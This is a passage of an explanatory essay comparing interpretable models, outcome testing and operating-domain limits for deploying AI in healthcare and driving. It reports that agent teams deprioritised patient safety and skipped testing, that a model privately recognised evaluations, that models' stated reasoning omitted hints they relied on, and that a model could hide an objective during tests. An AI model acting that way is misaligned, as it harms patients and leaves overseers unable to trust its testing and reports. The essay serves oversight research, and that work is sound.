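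Testing on such records could not have caught the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The records show only what happened with intensive care, so a model that predicts 5% scores better than one that predicts 20%. A larger test on these records, or a separate test on the asthma patients in them, would give the same result. But if doctors use the predictions to decide whom to send home, the better-scoring model would lead them to send home asthma patients who face a 20% risk of death there.

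In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption that fails here, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk of dying at home. They needed it because their database covered only hospital patients, and they considered it unethical to send patients home at random to test it.

The estimate of the network's potential savings rests on a similar assumption. In the 2005 test, the network would have sent 394 of 686 patients home, while doctors had sent home 280. Each group had five dire outcomes. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year for patients in American emergency departments. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the published counts imply that three of the five dire outcomes were among them. Their rate of dire outcomes was therefore 2.3% with hospital treatment,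 and nobody knows what it would have been at home.

The team could have repaired the network's handling of asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients. They still decided not to deploy it because it might have learned other patterns like this one. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive care and so look safer than they are, and nobody could check by reading the network whether it had learned this. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team only had to change one weight to fix it.

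This fear was probably justified. For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients of the first study. It has the form

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + terms for some pairs of variables,

where *b* is a constant and each *f* is a curve that a doctor can inspect as a graph. The model used 46 variables and 10 pairs. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk to that American scientific society, Caruana said the old network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, along with one for heart disease.

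A readable model shows a pattern but not its cause. The graph for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump. They could not tell whether the second arose because doctors treat the very old differently or was an artefact of the model. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. A misleading pattern that agreed with what doctors believed might well have stayed in the model.

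### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions…* in 2019. She argued that nobody should use a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

Rudin also rejected the common compromise of keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards with a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, it could replace the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong for the other 10% of cases, and users cannot trust either model. Agarwal, Melnick and Caruana made a similar complaint in 2021 about LIME, a popular tool that imitates a model's behaviour around a single case.

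Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

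Caruana and colleagues see more of a trade-off. They write that the most accurate of the usual methods tend to be unreadable, and they present their own model as a way round this. The pneumonia figures mostly support Rudin, though:

| Model | Readable | AUC, 2,287 patients (dire outcomes) | AUC, 14,199 patients (deaths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | No | 0.863 | about 0.86 |
| Boosted trees | No | – | 0.849 |
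| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Rule learner | Yes | 0.851 | – |
| Caruana's additive model | Yes | – | 0.857 |

Much of the gap between the network's 0.863 and logistic regression's 0.774 comes from one poor logistic regression result. The regression had scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that its method of selecting variables caused the lower score. The rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules, and the difference between its score and the network's was not statistically significant. The project that became the standard example of giving up accuracy for safety therefore had a readable model almost as accurate as the network.

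Small losses of accuracy can still be expensive. Cooper and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point reduction in admissions would save about $89 million a year, and concluded that hospitals should seek the most accurate models possible.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 variables, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed as well as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783. But it had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers took three patients and showed only the six terms that added most to each one's risk. Another pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed in the graphs that nobody checks.

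All these models work on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Images are harder because a pixel means nothing by itself, but Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain each decision by showing similar parts of known examples. For open-ended work with language, no readable model comes close to what large language models can do.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

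A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee described a case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Early in the pandemic, developers trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one collection and the negatives from another. The networks scored almost perfectly on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals.

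DeGrave and colleagues used one technique that highlights the parts of an image that affect the prediction, and another that alters the image to change the prediction. They found that the networks relied partly on the markers technicians add to show left and right, and on the position of patients' shoulders, both of which differed between the collections.

Testing at other hospitals was enough to reveal this failure. The explanation also showed what a developer would have to change, and that the problem could go unnoticed at a new hospital with the same habits. The asthma error is harder to catch by testing at other hospitals. It appeared in data from 78 hospitals, presumably because most of them treated asthma patients with the same urgency.

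### A diagnosis and its remedies

If explanations show which repairs will work, a good diagnosis should separate useful remedies from useless ones. This can be checked against a recent study of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that a team of agents can behave less ethically than one agent running the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

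In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In the 100-patient test, treating only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would have cost an average of $1,445 across all 100. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

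Teams of one manager and eight coders favoured it less than single agents did. The gap varied widely among the five Claude models in the study. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data, so they less often saw that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did see it, they were less likely to attempt a fix. The researchers then compared runs while holding these three behaviours constant (testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix). If diffusion of responsibility causes the gap, most of it should disappear in that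 comparison, and it did:

| Compared with the ordinary team | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | With the three behaviours held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. The diagnosis fits both the success of this remedy and the failure of another, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system.

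In another version, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do. This failure to close the gap is more surprising, because this version also gave one agent responsibility. It probably failed because it still relied on coders to notice problems, and the manager could not edit files.

The researchers arrived at the diagnosis partly by seeing the safety lead succeed, so the diagnosis did not predict that success. Their work on consulting proposals comes closer to a prediction. They gave teams an independent ethics lead, and with Claude Opus 4.1 those teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

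The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, raised the share of sepsis cases caught but did not make agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious. Someone who knew only the diagnosis of the failure would have had little reason to try the document, yet the most reliable remedy combined it with the lead.

The explanation was also weaker on a second programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models, but the combined remedy still brought teams close to the single agent's level for four of them.

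The labels behind the analysis are also open to some doubt. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 each run's final result before it read the transcripts and recorded which behaviours occurred. They required a quotation for every behaviour it recorded, but knowing the result may still have influenced what it looked for. That would make the three behaviours seem to explain more than they do.

### What partial explanations offer

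The main objection to this view is that nobody can yet fully explain a large language model, so requiring a full explanation before deployment would rule out nearly every current use, including many where mistakes do little harm. The leading interpretability teams have changed their plans in ways that support this objection.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving particular problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. Its team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that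 translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people can now understand most of the neurons, or basic computing units, in even the largest models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, a deployer who knows what most neurons respond to does not yet know which loan files or discharge letters the model will get wrong.

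Partial explanations can answer narrower questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another model's internal state in words and a second to reconstruct that state from the description alone. A better reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the state. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, so error rates measured in testing may not hold after deployment. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

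Such tools may become more necessary as models improve. Many models write out their reasoning, and developers read it to look for problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for developers to read.

Partial explanations can also show that a repair has failed even though the test results look good. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check whether it gets questions on the subject wrong. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined the neurons of models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. As with the asthma patients, the usual test can give the wrong result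 a good score, because a model that has only hidden the knowledge can do as well as one that has lost it.

These methods need access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models such as Claude do not have. A hospital that uses a closed model to draft discharge letters has to rely on what the developer investigates and chooses to publish. To predict pneumonia risk from 46 variables, the hospital can instead use a model that its own doctors can read and correct, with little or no loss of accuracy.

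## The view that measured outcomes are enough

A hospital can measure how well a model performs without knowing how it works. Some philosophers and researchers hold that good results in the intended use are enough to justify that use, even if nobody can explain how the model gets them. They usually argue from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments whose effects nobody could explain.

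### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain.

London argues that in medicine a measured effect is often better established than the theory behind it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than the comparison group.

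London concludes that choosing a less accurate AI model because people can interpret it puts patients at risk. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), a reply to London, quotes his claim that, without firm assurance of some offsetting benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

London asks for much more than a low error rate, though. Developers should specify which decisions a model is for, much as a drug's licence lists the conditions it treats, and test the model on data from varied settings. Before doctors rely on it, a prospective trial should compare it with current care on outcomes that matter to patients. Such a trial follows new patients instead of reviewing old records. Hospitals should then keep auditing the model.

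London uses these conditions to answer the asthma case. The pneumonia network was right about who died under the usual care. It would have been dangerous only if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home, and nobody had validated it for that decision. But the pneumonia team thought it unethical to run the direct test, which would have meant sending patients home at random. London's conditions would therefore also have kept the network out of use, for lack of evidence.

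### Explanations of single predictions

In 2021 three researchers in medical AI, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, argued that explanations can mislead the doctors they are meant to help. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a reply by Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), the three researchers thought explanations can be useful for describing how a model behaves in general, but that a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense.

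Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, can mislead doctors. If the map highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the model found signs of pneumonia there, when it may have responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, as a more direct way to make models safe.

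Some evidence supports this view. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study in which heat maps did worse than clinicians on medical images. A review of the debate, *To explain or not to explain?*, cites experimental evidence that explanations may make it harder for users to recognise wrong predictions.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images and much less to health records, where each entry has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that a model relied on a patient's weight and blood sugar can judge whether that is reasonable, and can object if the model treated a worrying lab result as harmless. The reply fairly limits the criticism, but it only shows that doctors can catch implausible reasons, and a model can still be wrong when its reasons look sensible.

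### The open-box fallacy

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) develop the view into a set of conditions for permitting an AI system's use. They agree that evidence about a model's internal workings is relevant, but they call it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition.

Supporters of this view argue that understanding the mechanism is not necessary when people can check the outputs independently. If a model writes mathematical proofs and a proof checker verifies each one, nobody needs to know how the model found them. They also argue that understanding is not sufficient. A court could predict reoffending with three rules that anyone can read, but never check whether the predictions come true or let defendants challenge them.

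Konrad and colleagues also argue that models should be permitted for particular uses, not in general, because their abilities are so uneven. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not.

Their other argument compares models with surgeons. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how they think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for mistakes and the power to withdraw a licence.

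What takes the place of explanation is a verifier, a means of checking outputs. Konrad and colleagues distinguish three classes:

- **Formal verifiers** give a decisive answer within a formal system. Examples are proof checkers and the rules of a game.
- **Empirical verifiers** give evidence from observation, such as clinical trials or crash statistics. Software test suites belong here because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody tried.
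- **Social-normative verifiers** are institutional checks on decisions that affect people's rights or opportunities, as in hiring, credit and criminal justice.

If a task has no plausible verifier, Konrad and colleagues would not let a model make consequential decisions alone. The model could still advise a named person who is accountable for the decision.

### Scoring a triage tool

Konrad and colleagues propose that developers and regulators report Verification Coverage, a profile of six components, alongside scores for a model's abilities. Each component gets 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented for a given deployment, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

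VC = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆).

A single 0 therefore blocks authorisation, however good the rest of the profile is.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' online messages into urgent ones, which staff answer within an hour, and routine ones, which they answer within two days.

| Component | What it asks | The invented tool | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain Coverage | How much real use falls inside the authorised domain? | The hospital approved it for adults writing in English, who send 92% of messages. Staff sort the rest. | 1 |
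| Verifier Strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A nurse reads every message before replying. | 1 |
| Monitoring Maturity | Does anyone detect failures and changes after release? | The hospital counts complaints. | 0 |
| Accountability Clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The head of nursing is. | 1 |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Patients can ask why they are waiting and request a review. The hospital records response times and results. | 1 |
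| Revocation Readiness | Are there triggers and procedures for withdrawal? | The hospital can switch the tool off, but nobody has decided when it should. | 0 |

An equally weighted average would be 67%, but the minimum is 0, so the hospital may not use the tool yet. Konrad and colleagues allow a weighted average for convenience, as long as it never replaces the full profile.

Counting complaints does not satisfy the monitoring component, which requires a statistically valid plan. Konrad and colleagues take this standard from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), by Dolin and colleagues. A valid method has explicit limits on how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real problem.

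The hospital could meet it by having nurses recheck 300 random messages a month that the tool marked routine, and suspending the tool if seven or more turn out to be urgent. If 1% of all messages marked routine are urgent, which is tolerable, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the share has risen to 4%, the rule would miss the increase in about 4% of months. Naming the person who must act on the result would also fix the last component.

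No component of the profile sets a maximum error rate, so a tool that misses 1% of urgent messages and one that misses 30% could both score six out of six. Konrad and colleagues say that passing allows a deployment to be considered but does not require anyone to approve it, so the hospital has to decide how many errors are too many. The score of 1 for Verifier Strength is also generous, because a nurse may read a misfiled message two days too late.

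Assessors could also disagree about scores, for example about whether 92% is enough for Domain Coverage. In response to the charge of false precision, Konrad and colleagues propose requiring independent assessment and publishing evaluators' disagreements instead of averaging them away.

### Basu's study of hidden knowledge

Konrad and colleagues rely heavily on *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) for the claim that understanding a model does not mean being able to control it. Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, 400 patient cases and asked it whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had judged that 144 did. The model's answers flagged 65 of those, or 45%.

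The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. The probe's AUC was 0.982. Subtracting 45.1% from 98.2% gives the 53-point gap that Konrad and colleagues quote.

That subtraction mixes two measures. AUC describes how well the probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards caught. Comparing accuracy with accuracy gives about 96% for the probe and 70% for the model's answers, a gap of 26 points. The researchers also read the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed equivalent advice in other words. A refined search raised the share of hazards caught to 73%, which cuts the gap to 25 points even by their own subtraction.

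The probe may also have scored well partly by detecting where each case came from, which is easier than recognising hazards. A doctor wrote half the cases, and the other half were real patient messages. The doctor's cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages contained 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that only told the two sources apart would have an AUC of about 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%, better than the model's own answers. Basu and colleagues report the probe's score only for all 400 cases together, so it is hard to know how much it relied on the source of the cases.

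The better evidence for Konrad and colleagues' view comes from the researchers' attempts to correct the errors by changing the model's internal state as it answered. The researchers used four methods, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model built to work through named medical concepts.

| Method, at its best setting | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
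| Changing random concepts, for comparison | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Boosting internal features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing the state towards that of caught hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same kind of push at layer 23, twice as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The second method found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but boosting the top 20 had no effect on any answer. Even the most successful method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

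These results give reason not to assume that a failure can be fixed once it has been diagnosed. However, they cover only two small models and one task, and the researchers did not try retraining. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspect cases to a person. If that worked, evidence from inside the model would make deployment safer even if nobody could correct the model.

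### How often anyone measures outcomes

Relying on measured outcomes requires someone to collect them. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which examined the documents for 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The documents for only 62 devices (9.0%) included a prospective study for monitoring the device after it went on sale.

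The true share could be higher than that figure, because a manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in these documents. Konrad and colleagues and Dolin and colleagues also refer to the 9% as devices with a surveillance "plan", which is different from a study. Still, a hospital choosing a device can rarely learn from these documents how anyone will check it in use.

Reports of harm are not a substitute for measured outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had recalls. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice when software contributed to a bad decision.

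Evidence about patients is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the devices. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had trials. By London's standard, very few of these devices have the evidence needed to justify their use.

### Are models like drugs?

A developer can change a model with a software update after it has been tested, whereas a pill in the pharmacy contains the same drug as it did in the trial. American manufacturers can agree a change control plan with the FDA that sets out in advance what they may alter and how they will test it. Only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 reported such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Konrad and colleagues propose handling changes in performance through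 monitoring, with the power to withdraw permission. But monitoring detects a bad update only after it has reached patients, so a deployer also needs to test new versions before using them.

A drug trial also has a defined population, so a doctor can check whether a patient resembles the people in it. London concedes that patients often differ from trial participants and that doctors then rely on judgements nobody has validated. Even making the comparison can be difficult with AI devices. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* reports that only 3.6% of the approval summaries in the review of 692 devices gave patients' race or ethnicity.

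Another difference is that a diagnosis has no effect on a patient until somebody acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors may ignore or misread a black box, so patients could benefit more from a less accurate model that doctors understand. London's demand for trials on patient outcomes partly answers this, because the results would include the effect of doctors' reactions. A trial comparing the two models would also show which one helped patients more.

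Cinà and colleagues question the drug analogy because society already expects different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. They also reject the choice between trials and explanations. Because trials are slow and expensive and most new drugs fail, they would use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial starts. London takes the same high failure rate as a reason to distrust theories. Both can be right if people use explanations only to help choose which models to test, and then use the trial results to choose which to deploy.

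### Are models like surgeons?

Colleagues can ask a surgeon why an operation was necessary, and whether the surgeon considered the patient's weak heart. London replies that people often make up their reasons afterwards, so the answer may not describe how they actually decided. Konrad and colleagues make a similar point about language models, citing research in which models' written reasoning often left out hints the models had used.

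A model's stated reasons can be useful even if they aren't how it reached its answer. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is good. A colleague can check a surgeon's justification against the patient's records, whether or not it was the surgeon's real reason. A doctor could check a language model's justification in the same way, but couldn't do this with a risk score that comes without reasons.

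An exam tests only a sample of a surgeon's skills, but a surgeon who passes can probably handle similar cases. If models' abilities are as uneven as Konrad and colleagues argue, this inference is much weaker for them. Konrad and colleagues propose authorising narrower uses, but even message triage covers many kinds of case, and a model could fail on one kind while passing the test overall.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests of behaviour are often enough for claims about bias or narrow abilities. But they argue that such tests cannot prove the absence of a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same record as a model without one. Konrad and colleagues agree that looking inside a model is plausibly the most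 direct way to detect deception, and object only to requiring it for every deployment.

### What the view asks of a deployer

Neither London nor Konrad and colleagues would consider a vendor's error rate enough on its own. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that 2% of its model's discharge letters contain an error. The hospital should first ask what counted as an error, which kinds of patient the letters were about and which version of the model wrote them.

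The organization then needs its own results. For a month, the model could draft letters that nobody sends while staff write the real ones, and doctors could mark both sets without knowing which is which. Suppose the vendor claimed errors in 2% of letters, but the trial finds them in 3% of the model's letters. If staff make errors in 4%, the model may still be worth using. If staff make errors in 1%, even the rate the vendor claimed would not have been good enough. The doctors should also record how serious each error is, since a model with fewer errors could still make more dangerous ones.

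Before sending any of the model's letters, the hospital would have to name the person responsible, give patients and family doctors a way to report mistakes, and decide what result would make it stop using the model. It would then keep checking a random sample of the letters. None of this requires knowing why the model makes errors, but the results apply only to the version the hospital tested. The hospital's contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, early enough for the hospital to repeat the comparison.

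## The view that a model should be confined to where its failures are mapped

Supporters of a middle view think that a hospital that has measured a model's error rate on its own discharge letters should also find out which kinds of patient account for most of the errors, and let the model write letters only for other patients. This requires knowing the pattern of errors but not their cause. If the model keeps getting transplant patients' drugs wrong, doctors can write those patients' letters themselves, even if no one learns why the model fails.

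A system's operating domain consists of the stated conditions and kinds of case in which it is allowed to act. The idea is most developed in the car industry, where a manufacturer may limit an automated driving system to, for example, motorways in daylight.

### Four kinds of scenario

The industry's standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers systems that work as built but cannot handle some situation, such as a camera that loses the lane markings in low sun. Developers sort driving scenarios into four areas, partly by whether they are "hazardous", meaning that they make the system behave in a way that could lead to harm.

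| | Safe | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it as moving it from area 2 to area 1. For the insurer whose model gets 40% of letters about transferred policies wrong, those letters would be in area 3 until somebody noticed the pattern. Noticing it would move them to area 2, and sending them to staff would move them to area 1, even though the model would be no better at reading them. The standard's measures for improving safety include restrictions of this kind and handing control to a person.

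The aim is to make area 3 as small as possible. According to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no figures for how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur, and instead suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown hazard on a busy commuter route may do more harm than a thousand that each come up once a decade. Developers can assess known scenarios one at a time, but they need statistical testing to show that the unknown ones pose little risk, so a deployer with a good map still has to measure outcomes.

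*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a vehicle also needs a safe response when something suddenly forces it out of its operating domain. If fog comes down on a motorway, the car has to stay in control until it can stop. Confinement is much easier for a model that sorts letters, because a letter can be set aside for a person to sort later.

### One limit or several

In *When and How Severely*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tried to map the failures of Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a car's path from camera images and writes a short explanation of each plan. They ran it on 1,996 real driving clips, each with clean images and with eight kinds of image damage, including fog, darkening and four strengths of random noise (10, 30, 50 and 70). They defined the noise limit as the highest strength at which the error in the planned path stayed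 within 15% of its usual size.

The limit for all clips together was 50. Separate limits for each manoeuvre looked different:

| Manoeuvre | Clips | Noise limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 |
| Passing | 177 | 70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 |
| Obeying stop signals | 302 | 70 |
| Crossing intersections | 344 | 70 |

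Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights stand out even in a very noisy image, while squeezing past a parked van requires centimetre precision. If they are right, engineers cannot assume that the simplest-looking scenes are the safest.

They also measured how bad the failures were. When damage to the images changed the model's explanation, its path strayed about five times as far from its original plan as when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers sorted these cases into six bands of severity. At stop signals, 11.8% of them fell in the two worst bands, compared with 2.9% when keeping in lane. So the model tolerates more noise at stop signals but tends to fail worse there, and a map that records only the noise limit would miss this. (The bands measure distance from the original plan. Nobody counted collisions.)

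The limits are uncertain. At noise 70, the average error over the clips with a labelled manoeuvre was 2.214 metres against an allowance of 2.209, so half a centimetre kept the overall limit at 50 instead of 70. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals reached 70 only 56% of the time. The 15% allowance also permits a larger increase in error for manoeuvres that already have large errors, at 37 centimetres for stop signals and 20 for keeping in lane. The overall limit looked too loose, which is the dangerous direction, for only one manoeuvre, and that manoeuvre had seven clips.

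### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

NVIDIA's researchers took their slices from existing labels. Medical images often lack such labels, and *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model may do much worse on an unlabelled slice than its overall score suggests. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "hidden stratification" to refer to these unrecognised subgroups within a category.

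The simplest way to look for subgroups where a model fails more often is to list the subgroups in advance and label the test cases. Researchers did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. Of the 643 fractures in the test, 81 were of a type called cervical, and the model detected 91.1% of those. Cervical fractures made up an eighth of the total but about 7 of the 12 the model missed.

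A list only covers what its author thinks of, so a second method is to read the errors and look for something they share. A radiologist did this for a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

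In the test, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, which is why the overall score looked respectable. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated and are in much more danger. Confining the model to X-rays with drains would be safe but nearly useless, because it would be good at detecting only the collapsed lungs that doctors had already found.

### Searching for slices automatically

Reading through a model's errors takes an expert's time, and the expert may miss the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried clustering, in which a program groups the test images by the model's internal representation of them and compares error rates between groups. Among images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that would have led a person to the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method barely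 separated the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

Domino, a tool that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced three years later, works in three steps:

1. A separate model, trained on images paired with text, turns each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. A program sorts the images into slices that are alike in both content and type of error.
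3. The program compares each slice with thousands of phrases and returns the closest one as a description.

In the second step, the program looks for the slices that make the data most probable. The contribution of each slice to an image's probability is

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(correct label | slice)^γ × P(model's answer | slice)^γ.

With γ at zero, Domino would group images by resemblance alone. A higher γ gives more weight to putting images with the same kind of mistake in the same slice.

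The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they had planted slices, so they knew where the failures were. In some settings, they made a subgroup rare in the training data or gave it wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give its users a false sense of security, and the warning fits Domino because it missed almost two-thirds of the slices.

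The separate embedding was important to the improvement. On photographs, replacing it with the tested model's own internal representation lowered precision by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller when the planted failure came from a shortcut, probably because a model has to represent a feature to rely on it. Domino also needs only a model's answers, so customers can use it on closed models.

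A slice is useful to a deployer only if somebody can tell which inputs belong to it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed computer science students groups of 20 photographs that an object detection model had processed, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and checked whether the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower.

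| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
| --- | --- |
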